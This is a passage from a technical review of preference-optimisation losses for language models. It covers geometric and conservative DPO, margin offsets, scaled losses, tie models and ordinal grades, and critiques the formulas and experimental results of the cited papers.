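As the bottom rows of the table show, the seven-to-three pair has about seven times the weight of a unanimous one at a margin of 5. This side effect arises because the loss multiplies the seven-to-three pair's margin by 0.4 and so treats its answers as barely separated. If each pair could move independently, in small steps proportional to its weight, the unanimous pair's margin would grow faster at first, but the more ambiguous pair's margin would catch up at about 3 and then stay larger. The loss therefore keeps margins in the same order as the labels only if training stops early enough.

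This also affects the paper's theory. Furuta and colleagues derive a tighter bound than DPO's on the policy's distance from the optimum by assuming that geometric averaging produces a margin 2p̂ − 1 times DPO's. This assumption is about right early in training, when the updates differ by that factor. At equal loss it is backwards, because the geometric margin is then larger than DPO's by a factor of 1/(2p̂ − 1).

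The formula can also be read as DPO with a separate β for each pair, equal to (2p̂ − 1)β. *MixDPO* (2026) also varies β to represent strength of preference, but without requiring a label for each pair. It averages σ(βh) over a distribution of β and takes the negative logarithm of the result. If β is always positive, this loss has no finite target either.

### The geometric version of IPO

Furuta and colleagues apply the same blending to IPO, and here the formula needs checking. Replacing h by (2p̂ − 1)h in the ordinary IPO loss gives

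((2p̂ − 1)h − 1/(2β))²

which is smallest at h = 1/(2β(2p̂ − 1)). At β = 0.1 the target would be 5 for a unanimous pair, 12.5 for a label of 0.7 and 50 for a label of 0.55, so the policy would separate the closest pairs furthest.

The paper instead prints

(2p̂ − 1)²(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss follows if the substitution starts from soft IPO, whose target already contains the factor 2p̂ − 1. It is more sensible because every pair has the ordinary IPO target of 5 and the label only sets the pair's weight, which is 0.16 for the running example. But the gradient listed in the paper matches neither formula. For a label of 0.7, it reaches zero at 2.5 times the IPO target. Developers using the method should implement the printed loss and compute its gradient by automatic differentiation.

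### How the geometric loss performed

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on six datasets, and the larger PaLM 2-L produced every label. Three cover summaries of Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation, and pair the preferred answer from the original data with a new answer from PaLM 2-L. The other three contain step-by-step plans for everyday goals. Plasma Plan pairs about 60,000 human plans with plans from PaLM 2-L. Its "Skewed" version leaves out labels of 0.8 and above, and its "Stairs" version covers labels from 0.65 to 0.9, with fewer pairs at the higher values.

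The new pairs had many more moderate labels than the original ones, often peaking between 0.7 and 0.9. The summaries were an exception, with labels bunched between 0.5 and 0.55.

DPO received the same labels rounded to 0 or 1. To evaluate the trained models, PaLM 2-L compared their answers with answers from GPT-4. These are the shares of prompts on which it gave the trained model's answer a probability of at least 0.5:

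| Dataset | Before preference training | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpful conversation | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless conversation | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plasma Plan | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 24.5% | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 24.5% | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |

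Geometric DPO came first on all six. On summaries, it beat DPO by seven prompts in 1,000, which is not surprising with labels so close to 0.5. The large differences are in the planning tasks, and most of them are due to conservative DPO's poor results.

Conservative DPO's 35.7% win rate against GPT-4 on Plasma Plan is odd. Against plans by PaLM 2-L, the same model won 76.0% of the time, compared with 83.2% for DPO and 85.5% for geometric DPO. When the opponent was GPT-4 instead, DPO's win rate fell by 17 points and conservative DPO's by 40. On Skewed and Stairs, conservative DPO's win rate fell by only 24 and 27 points. Furuta and colleagues report that the gains from geometric averaging are statistically significant, but they ran each setting once, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

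The win rates also exaggerate geometric DPO's lead over DPO, because they turn the judge's probabilities into binary verdicts. On Plasma Plan, averaging the probabilities instead gives 54.3% for DPO, 45.5% for conservative DPO and 55.9% for geometric DPO, which reduces geometric DPO's lead over DPO from 6 points to 1.6.

The ordering also held for two open Google models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, trained on the planning data. Gemma-7B's win rates against PaLM 2-L on Plasma Plan were 79.6% with DPO, 74.3% with conservative DPO and 82.6% with geometric DPO. On the original pairs from the conversation and summary datasets, the three losses gave much closer results. In harmless conversation, for example, the win rates against GPT-4 were 32.7%, 33.2% and 33.5%, respectively. This fits the formulas, since all three losses are nearly the same when a label is close to 1.

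Furuta and colleagues also reversed some of the Plasma Plan labels at random. With 30% reversed, geometric DPO still had the highest win rate against PaLM 2-L, at 81.1%, but it had lost 4.4 points while DPO had lost 3.6. It stayed ahead of DPO because it started from a higher win rate, not because it was more robust to these errors.

### Does fitting preferences well harm generation?

Conservative DPO generated worse plans but predicted preferences most accurately on average. Furuta and colleagues measured accuracy as how often a policy's predicted preference favoured the same plan as PaLM 2-L's label. When one plan came from a person and the other from PaLM 2-L, as in training, every loss did well, and DPO scored 94.0%. DPO's accuracy fell to 61.6% when GPT-4 had written one of the plans and to 66.3% when GPT-3.5 had. Geometric DPO's accuracy fell less than DPO's.

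Their explanation is that modelling preferences and generating text are different goals. In the experiments, the policies always generated the most probable next token. If the reference model gives a mediocre answer a much higher probability than a better one, a policy that fits the preferences accurately may still generate the mediocre answer, while one that exaggerates them may generate the better one.

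A simulation illustrates this with a choice among 100 actions whose reward rises steadily from one end to the other. The training data cluster around action 20 and action 70. Conservative DPO recovers the preferences accurately, but its policy is most likely to choose an action with a low reward. DPO and geometric DPO put more probability on high-reward actions.

In this simulation, however, the final policy is proportional to the data distribution times e^(reward), which is the best policy for the RLHF objective with β = 1 and the data distribution as the reference model. A loss that doubles all the rewards therefore has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model writes a worse answer four times as often as a better one, and 70% of people prefer the better one. With an accurate reward and β = 1, the policy writes the better answer only 37% of the time. Doubling the reward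 difference raises this to 58%, but keeping the accurate reward and setting β = 0.5 produces the same policy.

So conservative DPO solves the stated problem correctly in the simulation, but the KL penalty is too strong to produce the result Furuta and colleagues wanted. DPO does better because it exaggerates the rewards, which weakens the penalty. The example supports lowering β but doesn't show that accurate preferences are harmful.

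The language-model experiments have a similar weakness. For Plasma Plan, Furuta and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.5 for DPO and geometric DPO. DPO did best at 0.1, the lowest value they tried, and geometric DPO did best at 0.3. They show no such search for conservative DPO, which they ran at 0.1, although it is the loss most likely to need a smaller value because it has a finite target that depends on β. For a label of 0.7, the target is h = 8.47 at β = 0.1 and would be 28 at β = 0.03.

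The different values of β also affect the size of the updates. Each update is proportional to β times the gradient weight, and the conservative and geometric weights are equal at the start of training. With β at 0.3 instead of 0.1, geometric DPO's first update was therefore three times as large on every pair. Optimisers that adjust their own step size would cancel much of this difference, but not the difference in where the two losses stop. The IPO comparison has the same problem, because the geometric version used half the β of ordinary IPO on every dataset, which at least doubles the target h.

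Plan length could also explain some of the gap. The paper prints each model's plans for two goals. For gathering laundry, the DPO plan had six steps, the conservative DPO plan three and the geometric DPO plan seven. For completing an online survey, the counts were eight, six and eleven. The judge's instructions called for "complete, informative" plans, and the win rates were not adjusted for length. Two examples are weak evidence, but a policy that stays closer to the reference model may learn less of the judge's preference for long plans.

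One result in the paper counts against the idea that fitting preferences harms generation. When Furuta and colleagues trained on the helpful and harmless conversations together, conservative DPO beat DPO on both the helpful (72.7% to 71.6%) and the harmless ones (72.4% to 70.3%). Geometric DPO again came first, with 74.1% and 73.7%.

PaLM 2-L labelled the training pairs, helped to choose which saved version of each model to test, and judged the final answers. DPO used only its choice between the two answers in each training pair, while the other two losses also used its confidence in that choice. Some of geometric DPO's lead over DPO may therefore come from matching the judge's preferences more closely. People agreed with PaLM 2-L on 81.3% of 861 comparisons between plans by PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, which is reassuring about the judge in general but doesn't test it on the trained models' answers.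 The labels also measured one model's confidence, so the experiments show little about how well the losses work on votes from people who disagree.

Finally, Furuta and colleagues tried training on new answers from the policy. In one test, a separate reward model supplied the labels, and in the other, the label was the policy's own predicted preference q. Geometric DPO did best in both. DPO got worse when it used its own predictions, since it treats a prediction of 0.51 as a certain win. The self-labelling test isn't a fair comparison with conservative DPO, whose weight, p̂ − q, is always zero when the label p̂ is q, so it learns nothing.

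No other group appears to have published a direct test of geometric DPO. The closest evidence comes from *ADPO* (2025), which compared soft and hard labels in 12 simulated scenarios. Hard labels did better in seven, mainly those with heavy random noise, while soft labels did better in two of the three where the test data differed from the training data. This suggests that which labels work better can depend on the type of noise. Testing Furuta and colleagues' explanation on language models would require tuning β for conservative DPO as well and comparing the losses at equal KL.

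### Requiring a larger gap

Annotators can also say directly how much better the winner is. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked them to choose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The loss for the helpfulness reward model then subtracts an offset δ that depends on the grade:

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) − δ)

Meta calls δ the margin, a word already in use here for m. It tried a small set of offsets (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The accuracies on held-out pairs were:

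| Annotators' grade | No offset | Small offsets | Large offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain was about half a point on average and 1.6 points at most. As a side effect, the offsets pushed the reward scores into two separate clusters, and larger offsets made the split stronger. Meta warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the scores.

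This is expected from the formula, because an offset, unlike a probability target, does not stop the difference in rewards from growing. With δ = 1, the gradient weight is still 0.5 when the difference reaches 1, the same as in an ordinary loss at a difference of zero. The difference keeps growing for all pairs, and at equal loss it is larger for pairs with a larger offset.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. *Llama 2* reports that annotators called many more pairs nearly equal as the models improved. Those pairs have an offset of zero, which may also limit the value of grades.

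*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that offsets alone brought only minor gains for reward models trained on pairs with strong preferences, because the answers were already far apart. Soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly, and combining them with offsets was particularly effective. A developer without graded annotations can also set the offset from a reward model's confidence, as *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) does.

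Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the idea to DPO. The loss is

−log σ(m − δ)

In most of the experiments, δ is the logarithm of d, the difference between the two answers' scores, so δ is negative when d is below 1. At the start of training, the gradient weight is d/(1 + d), which is 0.09 for a difference of 0.1, 0.5 for a difference of 1 and 0.67 for a difference of 2. The method therefore often reduces the updates from close pairs, as geometric DPO does, in addition to requiring a larger margin for clear ones.

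Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large, an old and small model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave each review a score between 0 and 2, so no offset could exceed 0.69. They trained models with both losses at many values of β, then selected those for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL divergence. The offset loss produced all of the selected models with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. When they trained a larger model to avoid toxic text, the offset loss produced all of the selected models with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, but 57% with 10,000. Its advantage may therefore fade as data increase.

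These comparisons are more convincing than ones at a single β, because a loss can't get a better result just by moving the model further from the reference model. The choice of offset also mattered. The film-review models reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 when the offset used the logarithm of d, but only at a divergence of about 1 when it used d itself.

The results with human ratings were less clear. Amini and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, taking the offset from ratings on a seven-point scale. With GPT-4 as the judge, the offset model's summaries beat DPO's on 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of 100 prompts at five sampling temperatures. The standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result is more than two standard errors from 50%.

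*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports modest gains from setting a margin for each pair. The average of the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores rose from 40.7 with DPO to 42.0 for Llama-3-8B, and from 19.9 to 21.0 for a Mistral model. A rival method that adjusts β instead of setting a margin scored 42.9 and 20.5. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) shows theoretically that, however inaccurate the ratings are, some setting of its method does at least as well as DPO, though the developer still has to find that setting.

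### Counting clear pairs more than once

A simpler option is to multiply the loss by the grade. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, did this with graded comparisons that Nvidia collected for the HelpSteer2 prompts. If d is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the scaled Bradley-Terry loss is

−d log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

This is equivalent to including a "much better" pair three times in the dataset. The gradient weight is d(1 − q), so again there is no finite target.

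Offsets and multiples behave differently as training goes on. The table gives the gradient weights for a "slightly better" and a "much better" pair, using 1 and 3 as either the offsets or the multiples.

| Difference in reward | Offset: slightly better | Offset: much better | Multiple: slightly better | Multiple: much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
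| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

With a multiple, the clear pair always has three times the weight of the close one at the same difference in reward. With an offset, the ratio starts at 1.3 and grows to nearly 7 as the difference increases, because the loss keeps widening the clear pair's gap after it has almost stopped widening the close pair's. Wang and colleagues argue that an offset can make a reward model unlearn a correct ranking. If the model scores the winner of a "much better" pair 1 point above the loser, the loss is 2.13 with an offset and 0.94 with a multiple. They also expect multiples to reduce the effect of annotation mistakes, since annotators are more likely to err on slight preferences.

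On RewardBench, the ordinary and offset losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When the reward model was first trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order. These leads are small, and Wang and colleagues chose each model's learning rate and saved version partly by its RewardBench score, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. They had also removed the 10% of pairs on which annotators' grades differed most. Putting these back lowered the best of the six models from 93.7 to 92.7, a drop about as large as the scaled loss's lead over the ordinary loss. They also left out the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero, so the comparison excludes the most ambiguous pairs.

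The advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The ordinary, offset and scaled versions scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, and 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard. They conclude that the scaled version is best and that preference strength is important, but apart from a slightly higher MT-Bench score (8.74 against 8.66 for ordinary DPO), the results don't support this. Switching to reinforcement learning with their best reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores to 57.6% and 85.0%, far more than any change of loss did.

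*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) keeps the scaled loss for its reward models because of the earlier result and reports no new comparison. *GFRIEND* (2025) multiplies the DPO loss by log(1 + e^(αg)), where g is the gap between the two answers' grades and α is a positive setting. This factor never falls below 0.69, so even a pair with equal grades pushes the policy towards the answer the dataset lists as the winner.

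A developer who has votes instead of grades can multiply the loss by a number based on them. Using 2p̂ − 1 gives

−(2p̂ − 1) log σ(m)

which has the same weight as geometric DPO at the start of training and, like it, ignores evenly split pairs. Unlike geometric DPO, it never gives a close pair more weight than a clear one at the same margin.

This loss also shows how conservative DPO differs from the methods that only weight pairs. In the running example, the ten votes amount to four unopposed votes for y₁ and three pairs of opposite votes. The multiplied loss uses only the four unopposed votes, while conservative DPO uses all ten. In conservative DPO, each pair of opposite votes acts like a label of 0.5, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model's likelihood ratio. Furuta and colleagues did not test the multiplied loss. Comparing it with conservative DPO, with β tuned for both,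 would show whether conservative DPO's plans were worse because it counts the opposite votes.

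## Treating a tie as an outcome of its own

Several of the losses above give close pairs little weight, and many developers delete them, as Meta did for Llama 3. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes discarding ties as common practice, and Chen's conference slides give Qwen 2 as another example. Huang and colleagues' reliability method continued the practice in 2026.

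Some datasets keep tied pairs but record a winner anyway. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a popular version of UltraFeedback, a dataset graded by GPT-4. Both answers correctly explain that Ninette de Valois was a ballet dancer, choreographer and company founder, and GPT-4 scored each 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred. DPO then trains the model to favor that answer over the other, and the pair starts with a weight of 0.5, the same as a unanimous pair.

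Discarding a tie avoids that mistake but loses the information that the two answers are close. It can also distort the labels of the pairs that remain. With six votes for y₁, two for y₂ and two ties, the half-vote rule gives a label of 0.7, while dropping the ties gives 0.75 and raises the log-odds from 0.85 to 1.10. Whether 0.75 is too high depends on why people declare ties, and two old extensions of Bradley-Terry make different assumptions about that.

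### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes a threshold of perception. An annotator perceives the difference between two scores with some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than log ν, where ν is at least 1. This gives

P(y₁ wins) = σ(m − log ν)

P(y₂ wins) = σ(−m − log ν)

and a tie takes the remaining probability. With ν = 1 there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry. In terms of strengths, P(y₁ wins) is s₁/(s₁ + νs₂), as if the opponent were ν times as strong as it really is.

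Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from the requirement that allowing ties should leave the ratio of the two win probabilities at s₁/s₂. It then makes the probability of a tie proportional to their geometric mean:

P(tie) = 2ν√(P(y₁ wins) × P(y₂ wins))

Since the three probabilities add up to 1,

P(y₁ wins) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + 2ν√(s₁s₂))

Setting ν = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. The geometric mean is largest when the answers are equally strong, so ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows.

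Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson. In both cases, two equally good answers tie half the time.

| Margin m | Rao-Kupper, ν = 3: win, tie, loss | Davidson, ν = 1: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 5 | 98%, 2%, 0.2% | 85%, 14%, 0.6% |

Suppose the true margin is 2 and a developer discards the ties. Under Davidson's model, the remaining votes split 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2, so the estimated margin is correct, although it is based on fewer votes. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the votes split 16.5 to 1, so the estimated margin is 2.8. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this kind of bias and proposes a correction.

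A developer can set ν from t, the share of ties on pairs that are about equally good, using ν = (1 + t)/(1 − t) for Rao-Kupper and ν = t/(1 − t) for Davidson. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18% of all judgements were "about the same". If t were also 18%, ν would be 1.44 for Rao-Kupper and 0.22 for Davidson, well below Chen and colleagues' values. These estimates are probably low, because ties are likely more common on equally good pairs than on all pairs.

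### The two DPO variants

To turn these models into losses, Chen and colleagues use the policy's own margin, m = βh, and minimise the negative log-probability of whatever the dataset records. For Rao-Kupper, the losses for a win by y₁ and for a tie are

win: −log σ(m − log ν)

tie: −log σ(m − log ν) − log σ(−m − log ν) − log(ν² − 1)

The win loss is the offset loss from the previous section with δ = log ν for every pair. The last term of the tie loss is constant. The other two terms push m in opposite directions, and their gradients cancel at m = 0.

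The gradient weights follow from the slopes of these losses, and can be written in terms of the predicted probabilities:

| Recorded outcome | Rao-Kupper weight | Davidson weight |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ wins | 1 − P(y₁ wins) | P(y₂ wins) + ½P(tie) |
| Tie | P(y₂ wins) − P(y₁ wins) | ½[P(y₂ wins) − P(y₁ wins)] |

At a margin of 2, a recorded win has a weight of 0.29 under Rao-Kupper and 0.27 under Davidson, compared with 0.12 in DPO. A tie has a weight of −0.67 under Rao-Kupper and −0.23 under Davidson, so training on it lowers the probability of y₁ relative to y₂ until the margin returns to zero. In both variants, as in DPO, no finite margin minimizes the loss on a recorded win.

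At ν = 1, the Davidson variant is equivalent to a soft-label loss. Its win probability is σ(m/2)² and its tie probability is 2σ(m/2)σ(−m/2). The loss is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, so the loss for a win is twice the DPO loss at half the margin. The loss for a tie is twice the soft cross-entropy with p̂ = 0.5 at half the margin, apart from a constant. The Davidson variant that Chen and colleagues tested is therefore the same as conservative DPO with a label of 1 for clear wins and 0.5 for ties, with β halved and the loss doubled. The doubling should matter little, because their optimiser, RMSProp, rescales its steps.

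Rao-Kupper treats a tie differently from half a vote for each response. With ν = 3, its target margin is 1.51 for a vote of seven to three, but 1.27 for six to two with two ties. Under Davidson, both votes have a target of 1.69. Rao-Kupper also pulls the margin towards zero twice as hard when every annotator calls a pair a tie as when annotators split evenly, while Davidson and the soft label pull equally hard in both cases. But the target is zero for both pairs under all three methods, so even with Rao-Kupper, a policy that has converged will treat them the same way.

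### Ties in translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues tested the variants on translation with BLOOMZ-mt-7b, an open multilingual model, and on summarizing Reddit posts with the smaller Pythia-2.8B. They sampled outputs from a model, scored them automatically and called the closest-scoring pairs ties, so no person declared any of the ties. The translation scores came from BLEURT, a neural metric that compares a translation with a human one, and the summary scores came from the implicit rewards of a model already trained with DPO. For plain DPO, they counted the slightly higher-scoring output in each tie as the winner.

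Adding these pairs to plain DPO kept the policy closer to the reference model. On Chinese-to-English translation with β = 0.5, the KL divergence fell from 51 to 15. It also reduced performance, most visibly on summaries. The table gives the share of 256 prompts on which a reward model, PairRM, ranked the trained model's summary above a human-written one, with the KL divergence in brackets.

| Training | Run with KL closest to 10 | Best win rate |
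|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 63.7% (10.0) | 71.5% (57.1) |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 57.8% (7.6) | 69.5% (70.7) |
| Rao-Kupper, clear pairs and ties | 68.0% (12.5) | 68.0% (12.5) |
| Davidson, clear pairs and ties | 67.2% (9.9) | 71.5% (54.1) |

At a KL divergence near 10, the variants were about four points ahead of DPO without ties. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so that gap alone is weak evidence, but the variants were also about six points ahead at a divergence near 6. DPO caught up when the KL divergence was allowed to grow. The Davidson variant did about as well as Rao-Kupper, so an ordinary soft label of 0.5 seems to provide most of the benefit on summaries.

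Plain DPO probably moves less when ties are included because their recorded winners are close to arbitrary, so updates from different ties tend to cancel. Chen and colleagues checked this by reversing the winner in every tied summary pair, which changed the win rate only from 58.6% to 60.9%. Labelling the same pairs as ties gave win rates of 68.0% with Rao-Kupper and 68.8% with Davidson at the same β.

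The translation results are harder to interpret. From Chinese to English, both variants reached a BLEURT score of 67.1 at KL divergences of 12 to 13, while DPO without ties reached the same score at 29. But DPO's score was still improving slightly as β rose when the search over β stopped, so its score at a divergence of 12 is unknown. From French to English, where the methods were compared at similar divergences, the difference disappears. DPO scored 76.5 at a divergence of 10.7, and the Davidson variant scored 76.6 at 10.3.

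The BLEURT score also didn't reflect a failure there. With β = 1, Rao-Kupper scored 76.3 on BLEURT, but its translations were 1.5 times as long as the human ones. It scored 26.1 on BLEU, which counts matching phrases, compared with 38.6 for DPO. Chen and colleagues associate such long, repetitive translations with a large KL divergence, but the divergence in this run was only 11.6.

### Recognising new ties

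Chen and colleagues also tested whether the trained policies could detect ties, using 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 tied pairs of translations held out from training. They applied the Rao-Kupper formula, with ν = 3, to each policy's margin to decide whether a pair was tied.

| Training, β = 0.1 | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on clear pairs | Accuracy on ties | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on ties |
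|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear pairs and ties | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. When DPO was trained without ties, its margins on tied pairs averaged close to zero only because large positive and negative margins cancelled out. On most tied pairs, the policy gave one translation a predicted preference near 1.

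The fixed value of ν puts DPO at a disadvantage, because a threshold that suits margins of 1 or 2 will treat most of DPO's much larger margins as clear preferences. But a wider threshold would not have separated ties from clear pairs well either, since DPO's margins varied as much on ties as on clear pairs. With Rao-Kupper, the standard deviation of the margins on ties was less than a third of that on clear pairs. This is the best evidence that a policy can learn to recognise ties, although the test ties were defined by the same metric as the training ties.

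For the published version, Chen and colleagues added experiments with other definitions of a tie. One experiment treated translations as tied if different metrics ranked them differently. Another, on school mathematics problems, treated two solutions as tied if all eight of the model's sampled solutions were correct. According to Chen's slides, the variants beat DPO in both experiments, and on mathematics they did so by preserving more answers that were already correct. This makes sense, because training on a tie between two correct solutions doesn't push the policy away from either.

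### A test with human ties

Guo and colleagues independently developed nearly the same Rao-Kupper loss. They set log ν to 0.5, which gives two equally good answers a 24% chance of tying. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where ties were pairs with identical GPT-4 scores, and on Chatbot Arena, where people had voted for a tie. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs with a clear winner and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to MT-Bench questions out of 10.

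| Data and measure | DPO, no ties | DPO, with ties | Rao-Kupper, no ties | Rao-Kupper, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | 76.4% | 75.0% | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback, MT-Bench | 5.94 | 5.55 | 5.85 | 5.96 |
| Arena, accuracy | 77.5% | 76.3% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Arena, MT-Bench | 5.50 | 5.71 | 5.52 | 5.83 |

For a developer who now discards ties and uses DPO, the relevant comparison is between the first and last columns. On UltraFeedback, switching brought no improvement. On Arena, it raised accuracy by one point and the MT-Bench score by 0.33. That is encouraging because Arena's ties are the human ones, but one point of accuracy is about the standard error for the 1,500 pairs in the UltraFeedback test set.

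Guo and colleagues also report better averages on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest gain, from 66.2 to 71.0 for Mistral, is not evidence that modelling ties helps, because it came from training without any ties, when the method is just DPO with an offset of 0.5 on every pair. With 20% ties, DPO scored 70.8 and their method 71.2.

### Four ways to handle a tied pair

If training on other pairs has pushed a tied pair's margin up to 2, what happens next depends on how the developer handles the tie.

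| Treatment | Gradient weight at m = 2 | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | 0 | none |
| Keep it with zero weight, as in geometric DPO | 0 | none |
| Use p̂ = 0.5 in conservative DPO | −0.38 | 0 |
| Model the tie with Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Model the tie with Davidson, ν = 1 | −0.23 | 0 |

Discarding a tied pair or giving it zero weight leaves its margin wherever training on other pairs has pushed it. A soft label of 0.5, in conservative DPO or soft IPO, brings the margin back to zero, as does an explicit tie outcome. At zero, the trained model's likelihood ratio for the two responses equals the reference model's.

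Under the RLHF objective, the policy should change the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of two answers only if their rewards differ. If a tie really means equal rewards, keeping that ratio is correct, although Furuta and colleagues objected that balancing two equally good answers has no benefit. Pulling the policy toward that ratio can also correct spurious patterns. If the policy has learned from clear pairs that longer answers are always better, a tie between a long and a short answer is evidence against that pattern, and discarding the pair removes the evidence.

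The argument is weaker when an annotator declares a tie because both answers are bad or because comparing them is too hard. If both are bad, a margin of zero keeps their relative probabilities the same but doesn't make either answer less likely.

Liu and colleagues tested the soft label of 0.5 on reward models. They kept the training set at 32,768 pairs, varied the share of ties, and used a larger reward model to label the pairs. For Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on held-out pairs was 92.2% with no ties, 93.4% with 25% and 92.7% with 75%. On RewardBench, the figures were 76.6%, 76.7% and 77.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the model did as well when ties replaced three-quarters of its clear pairs. When trained only on ties, it learned no ranking, because giving every answer the same score fits the data perfectly.

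Ties had a much larger effect on overconfidence. With 25% ties, the cross-entropy against the larger model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama, and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma-2-2B. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.69, so without ties both models' probabilities were worse than a constant guess, even though their rankings were good.

Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need Rao-Kupper, because it only has to rank answers, not predict how often people will call them equal. They also object to tuning ν and to the extra settings a scale with more grades would need. Guo and colleagues' results weaken the objection to tuning, since performance barely changed as log ν varied from 0.1 to 0.8.

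### From three outcomes to a full scale

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, answer the objection about extra settings by learning them from the data. Their method is ordinal regression, a standard way to predict ordered categories. It divides the range of possible reward differences into intervals, one for each grade, with a "roughly equal" interval in the middle. The probability that an annotator's grade is at or below a given level is

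σ(upper threshold of that level − difference in reward)

and subtracting the value for the level below gives the probability of the grade itself. With just three grades and thresholds at −log ν and log ν, this is the Rao-Kupper model.

Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the difference in reward is 2. The model then predicts "much better" 27% of the time, "slightly better" 46%, "equal" 22%, "slightly worse" 4% and "much worse" 1%.

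With these thresholds, a pair graded "slightly better" has a finite target at 2, the middle of its interval. If the difference grows past 2, the loss reduces it, which offsets and multiples never do. Only the top and bottom grades have no finite target here.

The targets stay finite only if the thresholds are fixed. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in its correct interval, the loss has no finite solution, because rewards and thresholds can keep growing together. They therefore add a penalty to limit the size of both. They also test a loss that drops the probability model and penalises the reward difference for each threshold it is on the wrong side of, so larger errors receive larger penalties.

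They report that their losses match or beat offsets, multiples and fixed soft labels on several benchmarks, and that about 85% of predicted grades on held-out pairs are within one level of the annotator's. The 85% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always predicted "roughly equal" would also be within one level on every tie and every pair with the weakest preference in either direction.

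Liu and colleagues' simpler approach, which turns each grade into a fixed soft label, also did well in their tests. On RewardBench, Llama-3.2-1B scored 76.7% with binary labels, 80.2% when ties were allowed, 81.0% with five grades and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. Allowing ties produced roughly two-thirds of the gain from using exact probabilities.

But the simulated annotators made ties unusually informative. When the probability of preferring y₁ was 0.7, they chose y₁ 40% of the time, declared a tie 60% of the time, and never chose y₂. The binary labels went to y₂ 30% of the time, so allowing ties removed every vote for the less popular answer. Real annotators who want the longer account of the sky would still vote for it, so allowing ties would probably help less with people.

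## Correcting for a known rate of reversed labels

If all three dissenters in the running example really preferred the longer answer about the sky, 0.7 is the right target. But if one of them preferred the short answer and clicked the wrong button, 80% of the annotators preferred the short answer, and a label of 0.7 understates their agreement.

The usual model of such mistakes has a single setting, the flip rate ε, which is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the true one. Flips happen at random and at the same rate on every pair. If people prefer y₁ with probability p, the dataset records a win for y₁ with probability

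(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

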